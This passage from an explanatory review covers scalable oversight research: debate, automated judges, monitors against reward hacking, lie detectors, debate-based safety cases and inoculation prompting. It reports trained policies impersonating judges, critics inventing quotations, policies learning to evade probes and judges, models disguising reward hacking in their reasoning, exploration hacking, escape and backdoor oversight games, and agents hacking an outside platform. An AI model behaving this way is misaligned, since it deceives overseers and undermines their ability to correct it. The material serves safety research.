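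Consultancy can be an unfairly weak baseline, because a model that has to defend an answer it would not have given is a worse adviser than one that gives its own opinion. The comparison also depends on how readily the judge agrees with the consultant. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explained that the model judge in an earlier experiment had sided with the consultant about 90% of the time, so stronger consultants were bound to make it less accurate. His team trained a better-calibrated judge to test whether this tendency fully explained debate's advantage, and the advantage remained.

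### What the debaters know that the judge doesn't

The clearest early gains from debate came when the debaters could read a story and the judge couldn't. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer can leave out the passage that contradicts it. An opposing debater can quote that passage, which gives the judge evidence that neither debater could have invented. The advantage weakens when the judge can also read the story, which suggests to Elasky and colleagues that debate was helping judges find evidence as well as evaluate it.

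This makes debate a possible remedy for raters who see only part of what happened. In the CUDA example, where an assistant hides failed installations from a log, an opponent with access to the commands could quote the instruction that discards error messages. This works only if the judge can verify the quotation, because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent one.

Developers usually face a different difficulty, which is that the rater can see the whole program but can't judge it well. Elasky et al. studied this case with a strong model that writes a solution and a critic that decides whether to agree with it. A weaker judge, given the problem and the solution, decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy there is no critic, and the consultant defends its own solution and never has to argue for one it thinks is wrong.

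They measured judges by macro-F1, which averages one score for identifying correct solutions and another for identifying incorrect ones. Each score reflects both how completely and how precisely the judge identifies those solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The rater in the earlier example who accepted all 1,000 outputs was 95% accurate but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.49.

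Debate lowered the false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points for the three pairs of models that benefited, while judges rejected about the same share of good solutions. Training needs this kind of improvement most, because a false positive rewards a bad answer. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic to read, treating the critic's opinion as evidence to summarise.

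So the critic needs an advantage over the judge, in either information or skill, and the judge has to be able to use it. A developer can measure both before training. However, the evidence for this rule comes from only five pairs of models. The critics were also free to agree, and a single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, so this trial is closer to giving the judge a critic than to a contest in which one side must lose.

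### Judges with beliefs of their own

Carro's team chose topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. Judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterward. Consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

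Combining several people's verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote worked better, and accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Adding more model judges didn't significantly improve accuracy. The team also asked some judges about a related subtopic instead of the one debated, and their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and her co-authors count this as evidence that the benefit transfers, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

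Judges' biases can also make debate less effective, because exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes this point, and tests whether debaters gain an advantage by using rhetorical tricks on questions with known answers. If such a trick worked in training, self-play would reinforce it, and the opponent's best reply might be to use it too.

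Breaking an argument into small steps can make a judge's rare errors easier to exploit. Suppose a correct argument has 1,000 steps and the judge wrongly rejects one true step in a thousand. There is a 63% chance that the argument contains at least one such step. An opponent who knows the judge's mistakes will choose that step to challenge, and the whole argument will fail even though the judge is right about 99.9% of true steps.

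Random mistakes by the judge may also do more damage in debate than in ordinary training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds that learning from debates can lose a disproportionate amount of accuracy when the judge's feedback is noisy, and that competing debaters can be worse for learning than cooperating ones.

### Training a policy by debate

Kenton's 2026 experiment is the strongest test so far of whether debate can stop a policy from learning to fool its judge. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both solver and critic. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 67% of the problems by itself and did not change during training. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and if six accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

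The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them for training. They measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

When the team trained the solver on the judge's verdicts alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained one. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts continued to match the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters when nobody has the right answers, because a developer then can't tell when to stop training.

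The peak was also slightly higher. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 45\%$$

of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the truth.

Slower training may explain part of the delay in reward hacking, because the team used a learning rate four times lower for debate and trained the solver on only half of each batch. Debate also needed more steps to reach its peak. The team tested only maths problems with checkable answers, and acknowledges that persuasive but false arguments may be harder to spot on problems without them.

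The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. The team thinks that a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained solvers by debate on easier maths problems and also found that the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

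In one version, the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but the critic still learned to attack almost everything because it was rewarded for winning. The same reward can also counteract dishonesty. When the team instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, and the solver ended up about as accurate as before. This is a mild test, because a model made dishonest by an instruction may be easier to correct than one with a hidden aim of its own.

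When the team weakened the judge by limiting it to short answers without reasoning, the critic often invented quotations and errors, and the judge believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate again, although the reply used capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

Another experiment bears on whether the truth is easier to defend. The researchers trained a critic on correct answers, rewarding it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, but it learned slowly. Another version of the critic, rewarded for classifying solutions itself, learned to do so accurately, so knowing that a solution was wrong wasn't enough to persuade the judge. Saunders and colleagues saw a similar gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it.

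In preliminary tests for the experiment, critics that did not learn during training did no better than no critic. If this holds more generally, a developer who trains a critic once and uses it throughout a long run should expect the policy to learn to evade it.

### When the debaters are far more capable

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* compares debate with other games in which a stronger model tries to defeat an overseer. In one, the stronger model hides a backdoor in a program, and in another, it tries to escape from a fictional company. Each model has a separate Elo score for each role.

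When the stronger model is 400 points ahead in general ability, the estimated chance that oversight succeeds is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for detecting backdoors and 9.4% for preventing an escape. The chances fall further as the gap grows. Debate does best because judges improved with general ability while debaters' win rates barely changed. This was true on questions about common misconceptions, but on another set of questions neither role improved much with ability.

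These figures already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both models are equally able, and each point of general ability adds one point to both roles. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

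The estimates assume that the two debaters oppose each other, but advanced models might collude against the judge, which the framework does not account for. The general ability scores come from a public leaderboard of users' preferences, so they partly measure how much people like a model's answers.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The company trains the agent by debate and runs it in a data centre with no outside connection. The argument has four claims:

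1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well is wrong in at most a share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. An agent with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

How small $\varepsilon$ has to be depends on the fourth claim. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much damage as possible, and ask how many bad actions a disaster would take. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions before the company resets the data centre, and 20 well-chosen bad ones would ruin the research. An error rate of 0.2% would allow 20 bad actions on average. At 0.1% the average is 10, and if errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more is about 0.3%. But an agent trying to cause harm would coordinate its errors. If a single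 bad action were enough, 0.1% would be far too high.

The second claim depends on the judges. In principle, a developer could have people rule on every possible argument and counterargument about a question, and Buhl and her co-authors assume this would produce the truth. Debate is meant to give the same answer with much less human effort. This fails if obfuscated arguments win, or if the people ruling on the final points make systematic errors. Buhl and her co-authors expect random errors to cancel out in training. They suggest testing judges in trial debates on questions with known answers, but they don't know how low the systematic error must be. They expect getting good human judgements to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They also suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people tend to misjudge.

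The first claim also has a gap, because a model might avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Ruling this out would require evidence that the model hasn't passed up substantial reward, and nobody yet knows how to get that evidence reliably. Buhl's team does not think anyone can currently make a strong argument from the sketch.

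*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that safety cases for AI alignment have moved away from the practice of industries such as aviation, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify finished systems.

### How the measured errors compare with the standards

The trials best support the weakest standard that a developer might claim, which is that honest answers outscore misleading ones on average. If a win scored 1 and a loss scored −1, an honest debater would average about 0.15 with Carro's human judges, and a dishonest one about −0.15. But the false statement won 42% of the time. On any topic where it won more than half the time, a policy that recognised the topic would score higher by defending it.

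No trial comes close to showing that exploitable errors are too rare to matter. To establish a false positive rate below 0.1%, judges would have to evaluate about 3,000 wrong outputs without accepting one. Elasky et al. lowered the false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, so judges who had accepted 30% of wrong solutions would still accept at least 20%.

The judges' errors are also predictable. Model judges favoured long critiques, and weakened model judges believed invented quotations. A developer can restrict each tactic once someone has noticed it, as Kenton's team did with the word limit. Heavy penalties would be risky while critics win by attacking correct work.

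Kenton's experiment gives the best estimate of how much a judge's remaining errors hurt a policy that has had time to adapt to them. Even with debate, the solver's best accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower than with training on correct answers. Some of that difference may come from random mistakes that slowed learning, and some from the policy learning which false solutions the judge would accept.

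## Using automated judges to score training

Developers use models as raters mainly because training needs more scores than people can supply. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on 256 answers per step for up to 400 steps, or about 102,000 answers in a run that took 8 to 12 hours on one AI chip. At the ten minutes per answer that Wen's team allowed its students, people would have needed about 17,000 hours to score one run, and Wong's team repeated each setting ten times.

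Weak judge models remain common partly because strong ones are much more expensive to run, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026).

### Consistent errors

A single judge model makes its mistakes consistently. If only three human raters in ten believe the Great Wall myth, the other seven outvote them, but if a single judge scores the myth as true, the false answer can win every time. Some judges' scores vary from one reading to the next, but this only adds random error to any bias the judge has.

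Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automated scorers and concluded that the pattern of errors matters more than how often they occur. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still improved from 5% to 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. In another, researchers made a checker accept any answer containing a particular word, and the model ended up solving 0.6% of the problems instead of 86%. When the word worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

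Different kinds of scorer make different kinds of errors. On one set of maths problems, a fixed rule rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16% of correct answers and accepted 34% of wrong ones. A judge can also get worse at catching wrong answers as the policy improves. One judge without access to the right answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

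### Judges with the same blind spots

A developer might hope to solve this by using several judges from different companies, but that only works if they make different mistakes. Simple agreement is a poor test. Two judges that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of answers even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore built on a measure that subtracts chance agreement:

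$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

If the two judges agree on 91% of answers, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel's version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

The researchers had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama got 51% of the multiple-choice versions of the questions right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. A judge that resembles the policy may therefore overlook the mistakes the policy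 tends to make.

Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These results are correlations on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers did not establish why the mistakes converge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, with especially similar errors among models that share a developer or a base architecture.

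Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much a panel of judges is worth when their errors overlap. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel provides about as much independent evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

judges. The team built ten judges from five small open models, using two kinds of instructions for each. Their error correlation was 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of additional judges would be worth more than about five.

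More accurate judges shared more of their errors. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91–93% of comparisons, but their error correlation was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was wrong 6.7% of the time, compared with about 1.8% if their errors had been unrelated.

Six leading models provided as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate. On the same comparisons, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, where the leading models did worse, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

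Other attempts to diversify judges have had little success. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of judges from seven model families did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that cheaper, faster judges of a different kind made many of the same mistakes as language models.

These panels judged fixed sets of answers that no policy had optimised to fool them. Overlap in the judges' errors matters more in training, because a policy that finds one kind of bad answer that most of the panel accepts can keep producing it.

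### Training against a judge

Wong's team tested what happens when a policy does adapt. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments with a loophole that let it earn reward without doing the task well:

- In the programming environment, a correct program earned 3 points and one that merely compiled earned 0.5. The model could also earn the 3 points by replacing the function that ran the tests.
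- In the medical environment, the model earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer, and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion.
- In the biography environment, the score rewarded detail, accuracy and writing quality but counted detail twice, so the model could gain by inventing facts.

The researchers did not prompt the model to cheat. They ran each setting ten times, using a different random seed each time to order the training data. They counted a programming run as reward hacking if cheating answers outnumbered correct ones or if correct answers almost disappeared.

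They then added a monitor that subtracted points when it flagged an answer. One kind was a probe that measured the policy's internal activity and was trained on examples of deception from other tasks. The other was a judge, Qwen3 235B, which read each answer along with a general description of reward hacking and scored it from 0 to 10. In the programming environment, a flag subtracted 3 points, the same as the reward for a correct program.

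Without a monitor, every run on the standard programming problems ended in reward hacking. With the probe or the judge as a monitor, most runs still did. Training with the judge made the model only slightly better at programming, and training with the probe made it slightly worse.

### Random errors did less damage

For comparison, the team built artificial monitors that had the correct verdicts but gave wrong ones at random, so they were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time and the policy could not learn when they would be wrong. The 90% and 70% monitors prevented hacking and preserved programming ability at least as well as the realistic monitors with similar or higher measured accuracy.

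Wong and colleagues explain the 90% result by comparing the average reward for hacking with the reward for trying to solve the problem. A successful hack earned 3.5 points but lost 3 points 90% of the time, for an average of 0.8. When hacking typically began, the model solved about 35% of the problems it attempted, so honest attempts earned an average of $0.5+0.35\times3=1.55$ points. Subtracting 0.3 for the 10% that the monitor wrongly flagged leaves about 1.25.

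The same calculation can be applied to the other monitors, using the judges' measured performance before training:

| Monitor | Hacks caught | Honest answers flagged | Reward for hacking | Reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Random errors, 50% accurate | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |
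| Qwen3 235B, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| GLM 5.1, 85% accurate | 67% | 4.2% | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| Kimi K2.5, 92% accurate | 87% | 4.7% | 0.89 | 1.41 |

The Qwen judge had 86% accuracy but missed a third of the hacks before training began, so hacking already earned about as much reward as trying. The random monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well as the Qwen judge. It should have done much worse, because it initially caught about as many hacks and flagged far more honest answers. The random monitor probably did well because it kept catching 70% of hacks throughout training, while the policy learned to get past the Qwen judge, whose accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs.

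Judges not used in those runs also lost accuracy on the policy's answers. Accuracy fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. A policy that learns to fool one judge can therefore fool others, as the work on shared errors would suggest, although the researchers say stronger judges or better instructions might have prevented this.

### Stronger judges and easier tasks

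Accuracy before training did not predict which judge would work best. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were almost equally accurate beforehand, but GLM lost less accuracy during training. The policy trained with GLM solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained with Qwen. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy. Letting a judge reason before scoring helped Qwen but made GLM less accurate by the end of training.

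A probe trained on hacks from three earlier programming runs did much better than one trained on deception in other tasks, and it suppressed hacking even in runs with new seeds. But in those runs, the policy's internal activity shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores, a sign that the policy was adapting. A developer can build this kind of probe only after seeing the hack.

Heavier and more frequent penalties suppressed more hacking, but with probes they also led to more adaptation. In the strongest setting, where the penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct program, 40% of runs ended up giving only incorrect answers. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them stopped the policy from shifting its internal activity to evade the probe, but some hacking still got through. With judges, discarding answers instead of penalising them made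 no difference.

Training on easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. At the start of training, the model solved about 20% of the standard problems and 49% of an easier set. Only 60% of unmonitored runs on the easier set ended in hacking, and across monitored and unmonitored runs, hacking started about 70 steps later than on the standard set. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little. The hack earned more reward than honest work on both sets, so this is some evidence that training can miss a higher-scoring strategy.

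The reward calculation suggests one reason why easier problems help. If a flag costs as much as a correct program earns, and the policy solves a share $s$ of the problems it attempts, honest work pays better than hacking when a monitor with random errors has an accuracy above

$$1-\frac{s}{2}$$

The monitor has to be 90% accurate at a solve rate of 20%, but only about 76% accurate at 49%, because a model that can do the task has more to lose by cheating.

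The team then applied these lessons to the other two environments by making the monitors flag more answers, mixing in easier tasks, and either using a stronger judge or discarding answers that a probe flagged. In the medical environment, the improved judge reduced agreement with patients' wrong suggestions to the level of a model trained without the loophole, without reducing medical accuracy. In the biography environment, the improved judge eliminated the hacking, but only 32% of the claims in the policy's biographies were true, compared with 49% after training without the loophole. The improved probe barely helped there, because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training.

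Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed reward hacking without reducing performance. They tested one small model, knew each loophole in advance, and could label every hack. They also used examples from the same environments to set the threshold at which a judge's score counted as a flag. A developer who didn't know what the policy would exploit would have had to guess the threshold.

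### Scoring against a rubric

Many tasks have no tests to run, so developers write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have a judge check an answer for each one. Mahmoud's team trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions. They used two judges, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models that took no part in the training checked the judges' decisions.

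The researchers measured the share of items the policy had just started getting credit for that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% without rising. The weak judge gave about seven times as much wrong credit, but the two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions.

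A good judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

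Mahmoud and colleagues checked model judges against other models, which may miss the same errors, and they ran each setting only once. But the error they found in the rubrics is systematic, and a more accurate judge would only reproduce it more reliably.

### Adding a lie detector

A lie detector that reads a model's internal activity might catch deception that neither people nor judges can see in the text. But training with the detector could teach the model to lie in ways it misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested when this happens, using 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. An answer counted as deceptive if it contradicted information given earlier in the conversation. For example, an app's assistant might tell an executive that nothing unusual had happened when its log recorded a serious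 failure.

In their simulation, cheap raters preferred lies they hadn't spotted, and expensive raters preferred the truth. The researchers trained the detector on 5% of the examples and used it to decide which answers to send to the expensive raters. Such a detector can help experts find more lies in the same amount of time. Suppose 5% of 100,000 answers are lies. A detector that catches 80% of lies and flags 1% of truthful answers would send experts 4,950 answers, including 4,000 of the 5,000 lies. If experts checked 4,950 answers at random, they would find about 250. This comparison doesn't count the expert labels needed to train the detector.

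A truthful answer scored 1 point, an undetected lie scored 2, and a detected lie scored −1. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a policy that can't tell which ones it will miss scores $2-3t$ on average by lying. Lying would therefore score worse than telling the truth once the detector caught more than a third of lies.

In practice, the detector had to be much better than that. The researchers first used reinforcement learning. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the policy lied in more than 85% of its answers and learned to get nearly all of its lies past the detector. When the detector caught more than 90%, the policy became mostly honest, for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The starting model lied in about 22% of its answers. After training with a detector that caught 95% of lies, the policy lied in 8% of its answers, compared with 93% after training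 with a detector that caught 57%.

Even with the better detector, a lie it missed still scored higher than the truth, but it missed so few that the reward model didn't learn to recognise them. The protection therefore depended partly on the reward model's limitations. When the researchers gave the reward model more precise information about the scores, the detector had to catch a larger share of lies before the policy became honest. The protection may be weaker for larger models, which may learn the same pattern from fewer examples.

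Two constraints on training also favoured honesty:

- The penalty for drifting from an honest starting model mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With one that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but a weak one produced a policy that gave undetected lies about 90% of the time.
- Training directly on fixed pairs of answers, without letting the policy write its own, kept lying below 25% for realistic detectors. The policy had no chance to try out lies and find which ones worked.

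Cundy and Gleave say it is unclear whether a drift penalty as strong as theirs is practical for frontier developers, who use weaker and weaker penalties to train reasoning models. They note that reinforcement learning usually gives better results than training on fixed pairs. Their experiment did not measure how useful the answers were, the simulated raters followed a fixed rule, and the starting model had already been trained to be honest. The detector read the original model's internal activity, so the policy could evade it only by changing what it wrote. Wong's probes read the policy's own activity, which the policy could also change.

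A developer can catch more lies by making the detector more sensitive, but catching over 99% of them meant flagging more than 10% of truthful answers. When experts review every flagged answer, these false flags only take up their time. In a version where flagged answers lost points without review, lying appeared to increase again once the detector flagged many truthful answers.

### Choosing and checking a judge

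These experiments support using the most capable judge the developer can afford, preferably from a different model family than the policy. Before paying for a panel of judges, the developer should test the candidates on a few hundred answers of known quality and compare which answers each judge gets wrong. Adding a second judge that shares most of the first one's errors raises the cost but does little to improve the scores.

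The developer should also use those answers to estimate how much reward cheating and honest effort would each earn. This requires knowing the share of bad answers that the judge catches and the share of good ones that it wrongly flags, which overall accuracy does not show separately. If cheating would earn more, it may help to use a more sensitive judge, increase the penalty, or start with tasks that the policy can often solve and add harder ones as it improves. Rubrics should include items that deduct points for false or irrelevant claims.

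Because a judge's accuracy can collapse during training, the next step is a short trial run, after which people should check a sample of the answers the judge accepted near the end. At ten minutes each, checking 300 answers takes 50 hours, compared with about 17,000 hours to score a whole run by hand. Another model can help choose which answers to check, but it shouldn't replace the people, since the judges Wong's team kept out of training also lost accuracy.

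If the developer adds a lie detector, it should catch more than 90% of lies on the kind of task being trained, and the developer should strongly limit how far the model drifts during training. With a weaker detector, training on fixed pairs of answers is safer than reinforcement learning. In either case, the developer should keep another way of detecting lies that is never used in training.

The developer also needs to know when to stop training, and the judge's score won't show it. With Mahmoud's weak judge, the score on medical questions was still rising at the end of the run, but the policy's results on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. The researchers found a warning sign that takes less work to measure. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without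 the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the gap between the likelihoods with and without the rubric was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three checkers rated the policy highest.

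## Limiting the harm from errors that remain

Every method described so far leaves some errors that a policy can exploit. Kenton's team, for example, found that debate closed less than half the gap between training on a judge and training on the truth. A developer who trains anyway can correct mistakes as they are discovered, change what the model learns from rewards it shouldn't have received, or repair the model afterwards.

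### Correcting mistakes as they appear

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In that case, correcting mistakes as they appear is enough. Developers don't have to foresee unfamiliar situations, because if the system behaves badly in one, they can train it on what happened and change its behaviour before anything irreversible occurs.

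Suppose a system makes $T$ decisions, one decision can cost at most $\rho$, and $k$ decisions pass before the system can learn from any one of them. Christiano's goal is that the system's total shortfall, compared with a model that does what people want, should grow no faster than

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

If this is the exact limit, with $\rho=1$ and $k=100$, the shortfall over a million decisions is at most 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is at most a million, or 0.01 per decision. The system keeps making mistakes, but the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the number of decisions grows.

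If a single decision could lose a million units of value, the limit on average loss over 100 million decisions would be 10,000 units per decision. That is too high to be a useful guarantee when an ordinary decision is worth about 1 unit. Christiano's definition therefore excludes systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or take resources from people. Cotra's scenario ends with such an act, after which nobody can retrain the model.

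The low-stakes setting also doesn't solve the problem of inaccurate scores. Christiano's argument assumes that the developer can score each decision exactly. He wanted to separate the problem of finding a good objective from that of making a model follow it in new situations, and low stakes remove only the second. If raters share a false belief, as in the Great Wall example, new data from them would only reinforce it. Continued training therefore repairs an error only if someone later recognises it, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery. Christiano also warned that low stakes can still be dangerous. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, the situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none alarming by itself.

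OpenAI recently came close to following the process he describes. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access. It used the failures to build new tests and improve the training, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

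Other failures had effects outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Retraining can make such actions less likely, but it doesn't undo them. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. In Christiano's terms, this restriction lowers $\rho$, the most harm that one decision can do, whereas faster detection lowers $k$.

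### What a model learns from a rewarded mistake

A scoring error can cause harm beyond the task where it occurred. Training a model on a small set of harmful examples, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that reward hacking can also lead to this in the kind of reinforcement learning used for production models. A developer who counts only the tasks on which a model cheated may therefore underestimate the damage.

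In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest that rewarding many small shortcuts may teach a model to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and that the model can then apply this lesson elsewhere. They add that the resulting behaviour, including concealment, can survive later safety training.

One response, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, or even to ask for it. MacDiarmid's team applied this to reward hacking. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. If some of the programs in a training set work only on the one test shown in the prompt, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts to write code that works only on that test, then removes the instruction after training. Wichers and colleagues expected that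 the better an instruction elicits the bad behaviour, the better it inoculates against it. A developer can therefore try several instructions on the model before this training and keep the one that produces the most cheating.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models solved arithmetic puzzles in a setting where they could cheat by changing the code that checked the answer. With an inoculating instruction in the prompt, they cheated almost every time during training. When the researchers removed the instruction afterwards, the cheating almost disappeared.

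In that experiment, the scoring was wrong about as often as it could be, yet the trained models hardly cheated. The harm from an error therefore depends on what the model learns from the reward as well as on how often raters make the error. Rewarding a trick that the prompt requested can teach the model to use the trick on request, but rewarding the same trick when the prompt requested honest work teaches the model to ignore what people want, which is much closer to Cotra's training game.

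Prohibiting reward hacking while still rewarding it can have the worse effect of leading models to disguise it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers trained four models on programming tasks with prompts that prohibited reward hacking. The prohibition delayed the cheating and made it less common but did not prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often disguised it, even though the researchers had not rewarded concealment. When questioned, one model could still identify the tricks as reward hacks, but it described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

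In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) measured both the spread of misbehaviour and the effect of inoculation. They trained three open models, each with about 30 billion parameters, on examples of answers that game an evaluation metric. They then asked the models eight open questions on other subjects, under prompts telling them to exploit the metric, and counted misaligned answers. They also scored how much the models gamed new tasks without being prompted to.

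| | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers before training | 12.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| After training | 30.4% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| After training with inoculation | 14.7% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| Gaming of new tasks after training (out of 100) | 78 | 81 | 44 |
| After training with inoculation | 17 | 18 | 31 |

Only Qwen became clearly more misaligned on unrelated questions, so misalignment does not always spread to them. Inoculation reduced gaming greatly in two of the models and less in the third. Some of the reduction may have come from good examples that this version of the method mixes into the training data. A language model judged all the answers, and the models learned from fixed examples rather than reinforcement learning. Africa and Holmes cite another experiment in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

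Researchers disagree about why inoculation works. Some think any fixed training prompt would produce part of the effect, because the model ties what it learns to that prompt and behaves differently without it. But meaningless prompts have not worked very well, so the content of the instruction seems to matter too.

### Writing under one prompt and training under another

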